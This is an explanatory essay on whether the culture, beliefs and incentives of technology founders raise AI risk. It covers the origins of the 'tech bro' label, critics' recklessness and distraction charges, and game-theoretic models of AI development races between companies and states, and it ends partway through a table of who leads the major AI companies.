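# The "tech bro problem": how the culture and incentives of technology founders bear on AI risk

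## What the claim is and how it is supposed to work

A small group of people, most of them men from the technology start-up world, lead the companies that build the most capable AI. Critics say this group's background, beliefs and appetite for risk make a disaster more likely, and that different leaders would develop the same technology more slowly or with more care.

The claim concerns frontier AI companies, which train models at or near the highest capability of the day. Women's Agenda's *The 5 male ‘demi-gods’ of AI need our vigilance*, which takes the label "demi-gods" from The Economist, names five men at the top of these companies: Elon Musk of xAI, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. The article also uses the phrase "AI tech bros", the usual shorthand for the complaint.

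### The word

In African American English, "bro", short for "brother", has meant a fellow man of the same group for more than a century. Prospect's *The rise of the broligarchy* (2025) traces the word from there to the surfers who popularised it in the 1990s, and then to Silicon Valley, where it came to describe college-educated men in sneakers and hoodies who overestimated their own abilities. The early jokes were about programmers. Dictionary.com dates *brogrammer* to 2005–10 and describes a male programmer who acts like a bro, which was funny because people expected programmers to be geeks.

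The term "tech bro" is hard to date. Prospect traces the type to the 2000s, while Merriam-Webster's slang entry *tech bro* quotes uses of the term from the early 2010s. Those quotations are about money as much as behavior. In December 2013, a writer in The Nation linked "tech bros" to a backlash over housing prices and inequality. Merriam-Webster now defines the term as "a disapproving term for a man working in tech", with a narrower use for male founders and chief executives whose arrogance borders on megalomania. Some men cheerfully apply it to themselves. By January 2025, when several technology billionaires attended Donald Trump's inauguration, the term had given rise to "broligarchy", a blend of "bro" and "oligarchy", and the complaint was now about who governs.

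So the term now covers a style of dress, a temperament and a concentration of power, and evidence for one of these is not evidence for the others. Some critics of the industry dislike the term because combining these meanings suggests that harm comes from immature individuals, when the causes may lie in how the business works.

### From founder to danger

The claim is that who becomes a founder affects what founders as a group believe, that these beliefs affect how much risk they accept, that the risk they accept affects what their companies do, and that what the companies do affects how much danger results. The claim can fail at any of these steps.

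The claim first requires that the route to becoming a founder favour a particular kind of person, and that the favoured traits affect AI risk. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* describes a plausible filter, in which venture investors hear ten small groups of clever twenty-somethings promise almost absurd profits, assume that most of the plans are worthless, and fund all ten because one might work. Investors who work this way have little reason to prefer a founder with modest forecasts.

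Next, the group has to share beliefs that outsiders mostly lack and that push towards speed. Nathalie Maréchal (2026), in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, describes one such belief: if a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human mind, could solve all of humanity's problems, then building it as fast as possible is a moral duty. Liz Bucar (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley’s Vision of the AI Future Should Worry You*, calls such ideas an "eschatology", a doctrine about where history ends, and argues that they shape how AI gets built behind closed doors. In *The Rise and Fall of the Artificial State*, Chris Hedges interviews the historian Jill Lepore about her book. She looks for the sources of these beliefs in science fiction, comic books and the technocracy movement of the early twentieth century.

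But beliefs vary a good deal within the group, so anyone who explains its conduct by shared beliefs has to say which ones. *Is the AI doomsday narrative the product of a big tech*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares public statements and finds that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind have warned of extinction, while most heads of the larger technology companies, including those of Microsoft and Nvidia, have dismissed or minimised the idea.

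How much risk founders accept depends on their risk perception and their risk attitude, which are easily confused. Risk perception is how likely or how serious a person thinks a danger is. Risk attitude is how much uncertain loss the person will bear for a given gain. For example, one person might walk across a frozen pond because of her risk perception: she believes the ice is a foot thick. Another might think she has a one in ten chance of falling through but cross anyway to save five minutes, because of her risk attitude. A warning sign would turn back only the first walker, since the second already knows the odds.

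*The feminine rage against the machine* (Sharon Pearce and Williams, 2026) attributes women's lower use of AI to risk aversion, which is an attitude, and to the expectation that women will lose their jobs through reckless adoption, which is a perception, without separating the two. Women's jobs may also be more exposed, in which case a man with the same temperament and the same forecast for the economy would worry less because he had less to lose.

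Ignorance of the danger can't explain the behavior of at least some AI leaders. Capital Brief's *AI leaders can't sell doom and expect applause* recalls that in May 2023 Altman, Amodei and Hassabis all signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and then carried on building. That looks like the second walker, but a person may also carry on because he thinks stopping would leave the danger just as large, with somebody else in charge of it.

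The leaders' attitudes must also affect their companies' decisions, such as how long to test a model before release. For that to happen, a chief executive must have real discretion despite pressure from investors, boards, staff and customers. The legal limits on that discretion differ a lot from company to company.

The claim also requires that the companies' decisions change the odds of serious harm. One rash company adds little risk if a rival would release an equally dangerous system three months later, but a great deal if a single careless release can do the damage. Much of that damage would be an externality, a harm that falls on people who did not make the decision, as when a household burns damp wood because it is cheap and the neighbours breathe the smoke. Externalities weaken the need for a special explanation about founders, because a person with an ordinary attitude to risk will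 take too much of it when most of the loss falls on others.

### Reckless or distracted

Critics who blame the culture of AI companies make two charges that point in opposite directions.

The recklessness charge is that the culture makes leaders willing to gamble with disaster. Cal Newport argues in *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm* that an ideological commitment to superintelligence leaves the labs apparently incapable of reform. Remarks by Anthropic employees, which he read as implying that they would risk catastrophe for their vision of the future, persuaded him to call for outside intervention. He concludes that such people are "far too weird" to be counted on to act reasonably. Jacob Coxon, who did research at OpenAI and then Anthropic, makes a similar accusation in his resignation statement, which Rebecca Solnit (2026) quotes at length in *Yes They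 Want to Kill Us*. He alleges that both companies are "gambling with our lives" although their own staff privately fear the outcome.

Newport, as his title shows, doesn't believe in superintelligence. He criticizes only the attitude of people who think they may be risking everyone's life and go ahead anyway, which he considers reckless even if they have the facts wrong. In the passage that Talking Points Memo quotes, Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the industry, similarly thinks Coxon exaggerates what AI will do soon but still finds the thinking in the two labs dangerous and self-indulgent.

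The distraction charge is that the same culture makes leaders imagine extinction and neglect present harm. In The New York Times' *Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem*, the scholar Kate Crawford called the hand-wringing over superintelligence a distraction from sexism, racism and other discrimination in systems already in use. Her explanation, which Boing Boing highlighted, was that the loudest voices in the debate are affluent white men, and "perhaps for them" the biggest threat is an artificial apex predator. People who already face bias have more immediate threats to fear. In *Why are men so scared of robots?*, Pravina Rudra (2023) attributes the fixation to a "superhero complex" in geeky men and argues that it crowds out concerns such as the economic effects of automation and computer bias in decisions about jobs and jail. Her evidence for the motive is thin (Rishi Sunak's lightsabers,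 Musk's ten seconds in *Iron Man 2*), but the complaint about misplaced attention doesn't depend on it.

Stephen Cave (2020) makes a more scholarly version of the claim in *The Problem with Intelligence*. He connects today's hopes and fears about AI to the history of intelligence testing, eugenics and colonialism, and argues that people who equate intelligence with dominance will naturally expect a more intelligent machine to dominate them. An essay in Prospect on the extinction debate that followed Coxon's resignation adds that the industry has cultivated a myth of super-smart men whose creations nobody else can understand, and that the extinction story reinforces this myth. Divya Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues (2021) argue in *How AI Fails Us* that the harm to watch is already under way, as the pursuit of autonomous machines that outperform people concentrates power and decisions in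 an engineering elite.

Both charges can be true up to a point, since a person can overrate a danger and also be too willing to run it. *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (O'Sullivan, 2025) describes one way they might combine. In its account, technology "prophets" present superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can make it safe, and the fear then justifies building it. As accounts of AI risk, though, the charges compete. If the distraction charge is right about the facts, the disaster behind the recklessness charge is mostly fantasy. Critics can also draw opposite conclusions from the same evidence. When a chief executive warns of extinction, one may take it as an admission of recklessness and another as a sign that he overrates the danger. A critic who switches between the two charges can count any statement by a leader against him, which is a good reason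 to make the critic choose one.

### Four explanations and what each predicts

Suppose somebody did replace the present leaders. What happened next would depend on which of four things had been driving conduct.

Composition means who holds the leading posts, by sex, ethnicity, class, education and career. Avik Das (2026) interviewed two leaders of AnitaB.org, a non-profit that promotes women in technology, for *World needs more women in senior AI roles for balance*. One, Shreya Krishnan, says that women anywhere in leadership will have an impact. The other, Brenda Wilkerson, describes Microsoft engineers who couldn't work out why some of their virtual-reality headsets failed until a woman joined the test group and her curly hair cut off the sound. Her story illustrates how a uniform group can overlook faults, but it isn't evidence about whether composition affects willingness to gamble, as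 the tech bro claim assumes.

Culture is the set of beliefs, norms and habits that a group shares and passes on to newcomers. A woman who spends ten years in the group may absorb it as fully as any man. Selection is how people with certain traits, such as optimism, end up in the posts, as in the example of the venture investors and their ten bets. Incentives are what a person or company gains or loses by each choice, whatever they believe.

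Two hypothetical changes of leadership help separate the effects of tech leaders' demographics from those of their industry's culture. In the first, people of a different sex, class and ethnicity take over after rising through the same companies. In the second, the new leaders share the current ones' sex, class and ethnicity but come from an industry with cautious habits, such as aviation.

| Explanation | Different backgrounds, same companies | Similar backgrounds, cautious industry | Ten years on, if the posts fill in the usual way |
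|---|---|---|---|
| Composition | Conduct changes | Little change, unless career is the trait that matters | Conduct follows whoever holds the posts |
| Culture | Little change, since the newcomers learned the same habits | Conduct changes if the newcomers' habits win out over the staff's | Depends on whose habits took hold |
| Selection | Little change, since the same filter let them through | Conduct changes | The old conduct returns with the old type of leader |
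| Incentives | No change | No change | No change |

Only the composition explanation supports the simple remedy of appointing more women or more people from outside the elite. The others call for changing how people are trained and companies are run, how people are chosen to receive money and power, or what the rules and rewards are.

Real cases will be messier than the table, because the four feed one another. A separate post at Talking Points Memo argues that incentives produced the culture. Venture investors fear missing out, so founders raise money by telling them how much their product will disrupt, and an industry that rewards hyperbole and transgression for long enough produces people who live by them. On that account, even talk of extinction is part of the sales pitch. Mark O'Connell (2026), in *For 10 years I've listened to people say AI will kill us*, offers some evidence against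 taking this too far. Just over a decade ago, he spent months listening to believers in AI doom, when AI was still an abstraction to most people and the believers were on the fringe. He thought their rationalism, at its extreme, was a kind of madness. He did not find a marketing campaign, and there was little to market yet. However, most of the people he describes weren't running companies, so the belief may have come before the money, and investment may still have determined which believers became prominent.

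### Whether anyone in the post would do the same

The main opposing view is that the incentives row of the table is close to the truth. On this view, markets, rivalry between states and the positions AI leaders hold shape what they do, and their replacements would soon do much the same.

The mechanism is race dynamics, the pressure on each developer to move faster or spend less on safety because rivals may get ahead. Roofers bidding for a job face the same pressure. If one leaves out the scaffolding and quotes a lower price, the others must take the same risk or lose the work, however careful they are by nature. Similarly, if a cautious head of a frontier AI company delays a model for six months of extra tests, customers and researchers drift to a competitor and investors ask why. Either she speeds up, or her company falls behind and its caution stops mattering. *The AI doomers are getting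 doomier* (2025) describes the problem as perhaps more economic than technical, with competition pressing firms to rush ahead.

*Making Sense of the Death Race*, a companion page to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, tries to explain why people would pursue wealth by building something that could kill them. Suppose, for illustration, that an engineer puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% whether or not she takes a job at a leading lab. Taking the job then adds nothing to her own danger, and it brings wealth, interesting work and the respect of important people. Her reasoning is sound for one person, but when thousands of people reason the same way, their combined choices create the 10% risk. The page warns that simple game theory like this often oversimplifies real psychology, and claims only that it contains a grain of truth.

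Governments add to the pressure. Mother Jones' *The Trump administration’s hard-on for AI, explained* (2026) reports that the US president calls warnings about AI a hoax and insists that the technology is essential to American military might. A chief executive who wanted to slow down would get little help from his government. Timothy Garton Ash (2026), in *Are we heading for an AI Hiroshima?*, doubts that even a catastrophe would bring states together. Yet Mother Jones also argues that the administration sees AI as a masculine tool, powerful and "dominant". If that is right, rivalry between states is also partly cultural, and the counter-position can't treat it as fixed.

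Some also reply bluntly to the counter-position by asking why founders who feel trapped don't talk to each other and agree to stop together. Altman, Amodei, Hassabis and Musk have all said that AI may be catastrophically dangerous, and all four are racing to build it. There are only four of them, and they are rich, well connected and unusually good at getting difficult things done. They argue that anyone who says coordination is impossible should be able to say which step would fail.

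Some of the possible explanations are fairly convincing. Most of these men depend on investors for their power and may lose it if progress stalls. Each would need a way to check that the others had really slowed, and any lasting deal would have to include China. Other explanations are versions of the tech bro claim, for instance that each man overrates his own chance of winning, or that years of selection for devotion to progress have left him unable to see stopping as in his interest.

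By September 2026, Amodei had publicly called for a slower pace of development and, as Mother Jones reports, Altman and Musk had quickly endorsed the idea. Solnit notes that many people distrusted the sudden change of tone. According to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, Alexandr Wang, who runs AI at Meta, has written that a good outcome probably needs "the whole industry" to leave its default path. These statements fit the counter-position rather well, because each speaker asks everyone to move and nobody offers to go first, but a leader who had no wish to stop could easily say the same.

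A joint slowdown that each company could verify would distinguish the two explanations. A leader who is racing out of fear of rivals should be relieved to slow down after seeing that they have slowed, but one driven by the mission or the gamble will find a reason to keep going.

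## Models of an AI race: when leaders' attitudes matter

Game theory studies choices whose results depend on what other people choose. Researchers have used it to model AI races since at least 2013. It is useful for testing the argument about founders because a modeller can swap one leader for another while keeping the market and technology the same, and see whether the outcome changes.

### Two companies and one prize

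Suppose two companies can each race or hold back. The first to build powerful AI wins a prize worth 1. A company that races always beats one that holds back, and if both make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning. If either company races, a disaster happens with probability p. In a disaster, neither company gets the prize and each loses L, whichever of them caused it. To begin with, assume that p is the same whether one company races or both do.

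If the rival is racing, a company that also races has an expected payoff of 0.5(1 − p) − pL, which is its even chance of the prize if there is no disaster, minus the expected loss. A company that holds back gives up the prize but still suffers any disaster, so its expected payoff is −pL. The expected loss is the same either way, so racing is better by 0.5(1 − p). A chief executive will therefore race even if she thinks a disaster would be a thousand times worse than her rival thinks.

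If the rival is holding back, the expected value of racing is (1 − p) − pL and the value of holding back is 0.5. The loss no longer cancels out, because the company prevents the disaster by holding back. If L is 10, a disaster is ten times as bad as the prize is good. A leader who believes that p is 0.1 expects −0.1 from racing and holds back, while one who believes that p is 0.02 expects 0.78 and races. Leaders race if they believe that p is below about 0.045.

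| What the leader believes and does | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| p = 0.1, races | −0.1 | −0.55 |
| p = 0.1, holds back | 0.5 | −1 |
| p = 0.02, races | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| p = 0.02, holds back | 0.5 | −0.2 |

If these two people run rival companies, the optimist races whatever the other does. The cautious leader would rather hold back, but he expects the optimist to race, and racing then gives him −0.55 instead of −1, so he races too. To an outsider they look equally reckless. Replacing the cautious leader with somebody bolder would change nothing, but replacing the optimist with a second cautious leader would at least make it possible for both companies to hold back.

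Two cautious leaders would not necessarily hold back. If both do, they get 0.5 each, and neither gains by racing. But if both are racing, neither gains by stopping alone. Both outcomes are Nash equilibria, meaning that no player can gain by changing only their own choice.

The optimist sees a smaller risk than his rival does, but giving the loss less weight can have the same effect. A leader might accept the 10% risk but put the loss at 2, perhaps because he ignores most of the harm to other people. If his rival held back, he would race, because his expected payoff would be 0.7 from racing and 0.5 from holding back.

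All this changes if a second racer makes disaster more likely. Say one racer creates a 10% chance of disaster and two create a 20% chance. If his rival races, the cautious leader now expects −1 from holding back and −1.6 from joining in, so he holds back even though he will lose the race. He would do the same if two racers created any chance of disaster above about 14%. A good deal therefore depends on whether a company's entry into the race makes disaster more likely, and the published models differ on this.

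### Enmity

Most later work starts from the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In this model, any number of teams compete. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

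A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest case, nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. If a team reduces its safety by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s times e, because the difference only matters if the AI works. But with n teams, there is a one in n chance that the team would have won anyway, in which case the reduction only adds danger. The gain and the added risk balance when s = μ/(en), so every team chooses that level of safety, or full safety if the formula gives more than 1.

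With μ at 1, a team gains as much by dropping every precaution as it would by going from the lowest capability to the highest. The formulas for the different states of knowledge then give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
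| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Halving the enmity lowers the danger in every column, and removes it when there are two teams that know nobody's capability. Adding teams raises the danger here, although more teams can make the race safer when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the danger is greater when teams know more about capabilities. When everyone knows everyone's capability, the leading team chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by the enmity. A team with a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 1 therefore takes only 30% of full precautions, because if it took more, it would be worthwhile for the runner-up to cut corners and overtake.

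The number of teams and the value of μ describe the market and the technology, so they belong with incentives; a change of leader would not alter them directly. Enmity, e, is harder to classify. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, suggest that it might be low because coming first brings no great advantage, which is a matter of incentives. But e might also be high for cultural reasons, because a founder thinks his rival is a menace or because his colleagues have spent years telling each other that only they can be trusted with the technology. This would lower the safety level as effectively as a winner-takes-all market would.

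This model assumes, however, that every team knows exactly how much danger it creates and values a disaster at 0. So it can support the claim that a founder's hatred of losing makes AI more dangerous, but it can't test whether founders underrate the risk.

### When the size of the disaster makes no difference

Tan (2026) makes the strongest formal case that fear of disaster won't slow anyone down, in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. The players in his model are two states, though he means the argument to cover companies too. Each can deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI, an AI that matches people at most intellectual work) at a cost of I. With probability π, the system is safe and worth V. Otherwise, both players are ruined and each loses D. The player left behind gets a share S of the value, and Tan expects S to be close to zero.

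The player who deploys first can therefore expect (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I, and the one left behind can expect SπV − (1 − π)D. The ruin term, (1 − π)D, is the same in both, so it cancels when a player compares going first with being left behind. Tan calls this the "cancellation effect". Going first is better once V exceeds I / ((1 − 2S)π), whatever the value of D.

In a made-up example, the system has an 80% chance of being safe, deployment costs 1, ruin costs 20, and the loser gets nothing. Going first then beats being left behind once V passes 1.25, but deployment has a positive expected value only once V passes 6.25. Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region". If V is 3, the first to deploy expects to lose 2.6, but does it anyway because the one left behind expects to lose 4. If ruin costs 100, the lower limit stays at 1.25 and the upper one rises to 26.25. Making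 the disaster worse therefore doesn't deter players, and only widens the range in which they deploy at an expected loss. Tan also predicts that a "warning shot", a disaster that people survive, would fail to slow the race, because the winner would still take everything.

This is the column of the worked game in which the rival races and a second racer adds no danger, and it depends on the same assumptions. Both players must face the same chance of ruin whoever deploys, and a player who is left behind must face a rival who deploys at once, with an equally dangerous system. If the rival would wait, a player who also waits avoids or postpones the ruin, and D comes back into the comparison. Tan largely accepts this, saying that his model describes a race already under way, where a player takes the other's acceleration for granted.

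Leaders' beliefs matter again when Tan lets each player think its own system is safer than its rival's. Deploying first then has an extra benefit, which he calls the "saviour premium", equal to D multiplied by the perceived difference in safety. If a leader in the example above thinks his own system is 90% likely to be safe and his rival's only 80%, he would deploy even if the system were worth nothing, because he expects to lose 3 by going first and 4 by letting the rival do it. The worse he thinks ruin would be, the sooner he deploys. If both leaders think their own system is safer, at least one of them is wrong, and both hurry to deploy. Tan cites public statements by Amodei, Musk and Altman as examples of this reasoning. This is the paper's most useful result for the tech bro claim because it shows how overconfidence can be dangerous even in people who sincerely fear disaster.

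### Liability and prize-sharing

Tan proposes two remedies that change the payoffs without changing the players' characters. One is a private liability that falls only on whoever deploys an unsafe system. Because it enters only that player's calculation, it doesn't cancel out. He calculates that the liability must equal 2D to make a player as careful as a planner who counted both players' losses. In the example, that is 40, which raises the point of deployment from 1.25 to 11.25.

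As Tan admits, no player could post collateral worth twice the loss from human extinction, and nobody would be left to collect it. He suggests that players post money in advance and forfeit it if they deploy without an independent safety certificate, whether or not a disaster follows. Smaller sums would still help, particularly against disasters that people survive. The figure of 2D doesn't quite fit this scheme, because his equation charges the player only when the system turns out to be unsafe. His planner also counts only the two players' losses. If the players are companies, this leaves out most of the people who would suffer, so the right liability would be even larger.

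The other remedy is to share the prize. If the loser gets half of it, there is no advantage in coming first and the suicide region disappears. In the example, a loser's share of 44% is enough to match the careful planner, and the share needed rises towards half as ruin gets worse.

Bova and colleagues had already tried something similar in the Armstrong model. Under their "windfall clause", companies promise in advance to give away part of any enormous profit from AI. Suppose the winner gives half its prize to causes, and the companies regard losing the prize to those causes as only 20% as bad as a disaster. An enmity of 1 then works like one of 0.56, and the team with a lead of 0.3 chooses a safety level of 54% instead of 30%. They also found that companies have more reason to sign when the race is more dangerous, if the promise binds only once every competitor has signed. The promise would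 be difficult to enforce, because a company with that kind of windfall may be powerful enough to obstruct the courts.

These results matter to the argument about founders because they show that a contract can reduce the effect of enmity. A company whose leaders loathe their competitors could still behave as if they hated them only half as much, if the contract reduced what the company would lose by coming second.

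### When restraint can be stable

Several models reach more hopeful conclusions than Tan's. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report for the research organisation RAND, models two countries that each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that neglects safety. Exactly one country gets AGI, and the other receives a smaller benefit as the technology spreads. If the advantage of being first outweighs the perceived costs of acceleration, both countries are likely to accelerate. If the perceived costs are larger, cooperation becomes more stable, though the countries may still race.

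In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither did. The optimists in the worked game are in one, since each always does better by racing, yet they would get 0.5 each if both held back and get only 0.29 each when both race. The two cautious leaders are in a trust dilemma, in which each side wants to hold back if the other will. Katzke and Futerman (2024) use this term in *The Manhattan Trap* and argue that a race between states to superintelligence is also a trust dilemma, because it would raise the risks of a great-power war and of losing control of the AI. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a forum post, disputes the usual label too. In the worked game, at least, the label depends on what the players believe about the danger, so two players can disagree about which game they are in.

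*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) calculates where one game turns into the other. Two states each choose to race, which carries a 15% chance of catastrophe if they win, or to pause, which carries none. Their choices depend on the ratio of the harm from losing control of the AI to the value of winning safely. For two evenly matched states, with a winner-takes-all prize and moderate uncertainty about whether superintelligence can be built, the turning points are ratios of about 0.8 and 2.2. Below 0.8, both race. Above 2.2, each pauses even if the other is racing. In between, each pauses only if it expects the other to. When one state is well ahead, there can also be a fourth result, in which the state in front pauses and the other races to overtake it.

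The loss doesn't cancel here as it does in Tan's model, because a state that pauses can still win. Against an equally capable racer, it wins about a third of the time and does so safely, which lowers the chance of catastrophe from 15% to roughly 10%. "Pausing" is therefore closer to careful development than to stopping. If a state that actually stopped had no chance of winning, its restraint would no longer replace a dangerous winner with a safe one, and the result would be closer to Tan's.

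The paper is a preprint that has not been peer-reviewed, and two of its authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until it is safe. This is no reason to doubt the algebra, but the turning points depend on the 15% and the definition of a pause, which are both choices. With less uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, the turning points are about 1.6 and 8.9. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) also found that adding cumulative risks such as misuse and misalignment to a race game could create conditions for cooperation.

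The RAND paper and the moratorium paper are both about countries, and both assume that the two players view the costs the same way. They therefore show that a general change in risk perception could turn a race into a pause, but not what happens when one leader is much more worried than the other, as in the worked game.

### Racing and pacing

In most of the models so far, each player chooses only once, although Abraham and colleagues also extend their game to repeated decisions. Real companies watch each other and respond. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), written in September after Amodei's call for a slower pace, allows for this. In its model, two profit-seeking companies can change speed at any moment. Each company's profit grows with its own capability and shrinks with its rival's. A safety threshold, which could stand for the state of safety research, advances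 at a steady rate that is slower than a company at full speed. There is no danger while the most capable AI stays within the threshold. Beyond it there is a hazard, a chance per unit of time of a disaster that permanently ends both companies' profits.

In one model of an AI race, two companies either race, always going at full speed, or pace. Under pacing, a company that is behind still hurries to catch up, but one that is ahead may wait for it. Once they are level, they move forward together no faster than safety advances. When the hazard is low, racing is an equilibrium but permanent pacing from a level start is not. When the hazard is high, only pacing is an equilibrium. At intermediate levels, both are.

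One of their examples shows why there is a middle region. Each unit of a company's own progress raises its profits by 2, each unit of its rival's progress lowers them by 1, and safety advances at half of full speed. When both companies speed up, each has a net gain of only 1, so a hazard above 0.5 is enough to make both prefer pacing. But a company that slows down alone gives up the full gain of 2 and still loses 1 from its rival's progress, so the hazard has to exceed 1 before it will slow down against a rival who never does.

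At a hazard of 0.9, two evenly matched companies each get 0.4 times their starting profit by pacing and about 0.345 by racing, so both would rather pace. But if a company with a small lead tries slowing down while its rival keeps racing, it ends up with 0.340, slightly less than if it had never tried. That 1.5% difference is enough to keep both companies racing, even though racing leaves each with about 14% less than pacing would.

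What follows is an inference from Fudenberg and Koh's result, since they do not discuss the personalities of chief executives. In the middle region, profits, technology and hazard are consistent with either outcome, so something else has to decide between them, and leaders' expectations of each other are an obvious candidate. In the worked game, a leader who believes in the 10% chance of disaster does better to hold back if he thinks his rival is at least 43% likely to hold back too. Two leaders with identical beliefs about AI could make different choices because one has found his rival honest and the other has not. A culture that teaches founders to expect betrayal could therefore cause a race even if all of them fear the result.

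*Racing to Ruin* (2026), an earlier paper by the same economists, models a race in which a company that stops can't start again. That model also has an equilibrium where both companies race forever. The paper examines how the outcome depends on each side's beliefs about whether its opponent is rational. The math allows both the endless race and the better outcome, so experiments with human players are needed to find out whether real people settle on the better one.

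Leaders' values could also move a company from one region to another. The companies in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* care only about their lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that if the companies also considered the harm to society, pacing would be easier to support and they would race in fewer circumstances. More patience also helps, because the worst dangers of a race come late. A patient founder and a patient investor would have the same effect, so patience in the model could reflect either character or incentives.

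Even under the pacing strategy, both companies keep racing if AI is already far enough beyond the safety threshold, because waiting for safety to catch up would mean too much lost growth and continued danger. An agreement that would work this year might therefore not work in three years.

Hidden capabilities make pacing harder to sustain. If a company's new models become visible only when it releases them, some time after building them, it can race in secret until the first release. By the time its rival starts racing too, the company has a lead that the rival can't close. When the hazard is in the middle region, pacing survives only if the delay is short enough. When the hazard is low, pacing fails whatever the delay, and when it is high enough, a company will pace for its own sake, whether or not it can see what its rival is doing. The paper suggests that companies could commit to revealing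 their internal progress, for instance by letting outside evaluators work inside them.

This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found that teams are safer when they know less. The two models differ in what players can do with the information. In the 2013 model each team sets its safety level once, so learning that a rival is close only gives it a reason to cut corners. In the 2026 model a company can respond when a rival speeds up, and the prospect of that response helps deter the rival. Tan expects monitoring to have both effects, calming the race while AGI is far off and then setting off a sprint when the player behind sees that the other is nearly there.

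### The most optimistic developer

Some reckless decisions happen without a race. In *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider a group of people who all want what is best for everyone. Any one of them can take a step that affects the rest, and each independently estimates whether it would do good. If the step is harmful, it still goes ahead if even one person mistakenly thinks it would do good. If each of N people has a probability p of making that mistake, the probability that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

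Suppose five developers are each deciding whether a powerful system is safe to release, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly concluding that it is. The chance that at least one releases it is 1 − 0.9^5, or 41%. With ten developers it is 65%. None of them has to be greedy or unusually optimistic by temperament. The developer with the highest estimate of the system's safety determines whether it is released, and the highest of several honest estimates tends to be too high. The winning bidder in an auction often overpays for the same reason.

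This process selects optimistic decisions rather than optimistic people. The same reasoning plausibly applies to who starts an AI company, because those who thought it too dangerous would have stayed out. If so, founders would be more optimistic than the pool of potential founders, even if nobody had preferred optimists. In the worked game, a single optimist is enough to bring a cautious rival into the race.

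Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this position should defer to the group more readily. They could talk it over first, or demand stronger evidence before acting alone. In one of their examples, the true value of a step and the errors in judging it both vary by about 1 unit. If four people can each take the step, each should act only if they estimate its value to be above 1. If only one person can take it, an estimate above 0 is enough.

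The 41% figure assumes that the five developers make errors independently. If they all thought exactly alike, they would all be wrong together 10% of the time, and the figure would be 10%. This complicates the case for a more varied set of leaders. Members of a more diverse group might each make fewer mistakes and might talk each other out of some of them. But if any of them could still act alone, variety by itself would make it more likely that somebody went ahead. The curse also works in reverse. If a slowdown needs all five to agree, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly thinking it harmful, there is a 41% chance that someone blocks it.

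A culture can also spread because it succeeds. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) simulates developers who either always take safety precautions or never do, and the more successful approach tends to spread. In a short race where skipping precautions makes development 50% faster, the unsafe approach takes over for any risk of disaster between about 33% and 78%, although the group would be better off taking precautions. This happens even though only the developers who skip precautions lose anything in a disaster. The problem shrinks considerably when a few developers have many more connections than the rest. The real industry may be like that, in which case the habits of a few prominent companies would matter more than their number suggests.

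### What the models leave open

In these models, a leader's attitude can make a difference when the leader's own restraint lowers the chance of disaster, when the leader believes they are safer than their rival, or when racing and pacing are both stable outcomes. It matters much less when someone else is certain to race and would do just as much damage alone. Both sides of the argument about founders can therefore be right, under different conditions.

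These models don't show which conditions hold in practice. Nobody has measured the level of hazard that separates racing from pacing. We also don't know whether one more company at the frontier makes a disaster more likely, or how much a company that came second would lose. The results therefore depend on what the modeller assumes. A race will look hard to stop if the model gives everything to the winner, and players will have a reason to pause if it lets them do so and still win.

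The models also represent each company or country as a single decision-maker that can do whatever it chooses, so they can't show how much discretion a chief executive has.

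## Who leads the leading AI companies, who controls them and what they stand to gain

In an AI company, one person may decide how long to test a system while others can dismiss that person. Several of the people who run the leading companies changed jobs in 2026. In August, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping down* (Bonk, 2026) reported that Hassabis, one of the five men on the Women's Agenda list, was giving up the job of CEO but staying with the company. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the division's chief technology officer, was to become its senior vice president, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Google Shakes up AI Division as DeepMind Chief Shifts Role* (2026). Earlier that year, Elon Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, bought xAI.

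The American rows below reflect reports from 2026, while the French and Chinese rows describe 2025.

| Company | Chief executive or nearest equivalent | Earlier career | Founders (women among them) | Who can dismiss him |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Sam Altman | Start-up founder, then head of the start-up accelerator Y Combinator | 11 (2) | The board, which the OpenAI Foundation appoints |
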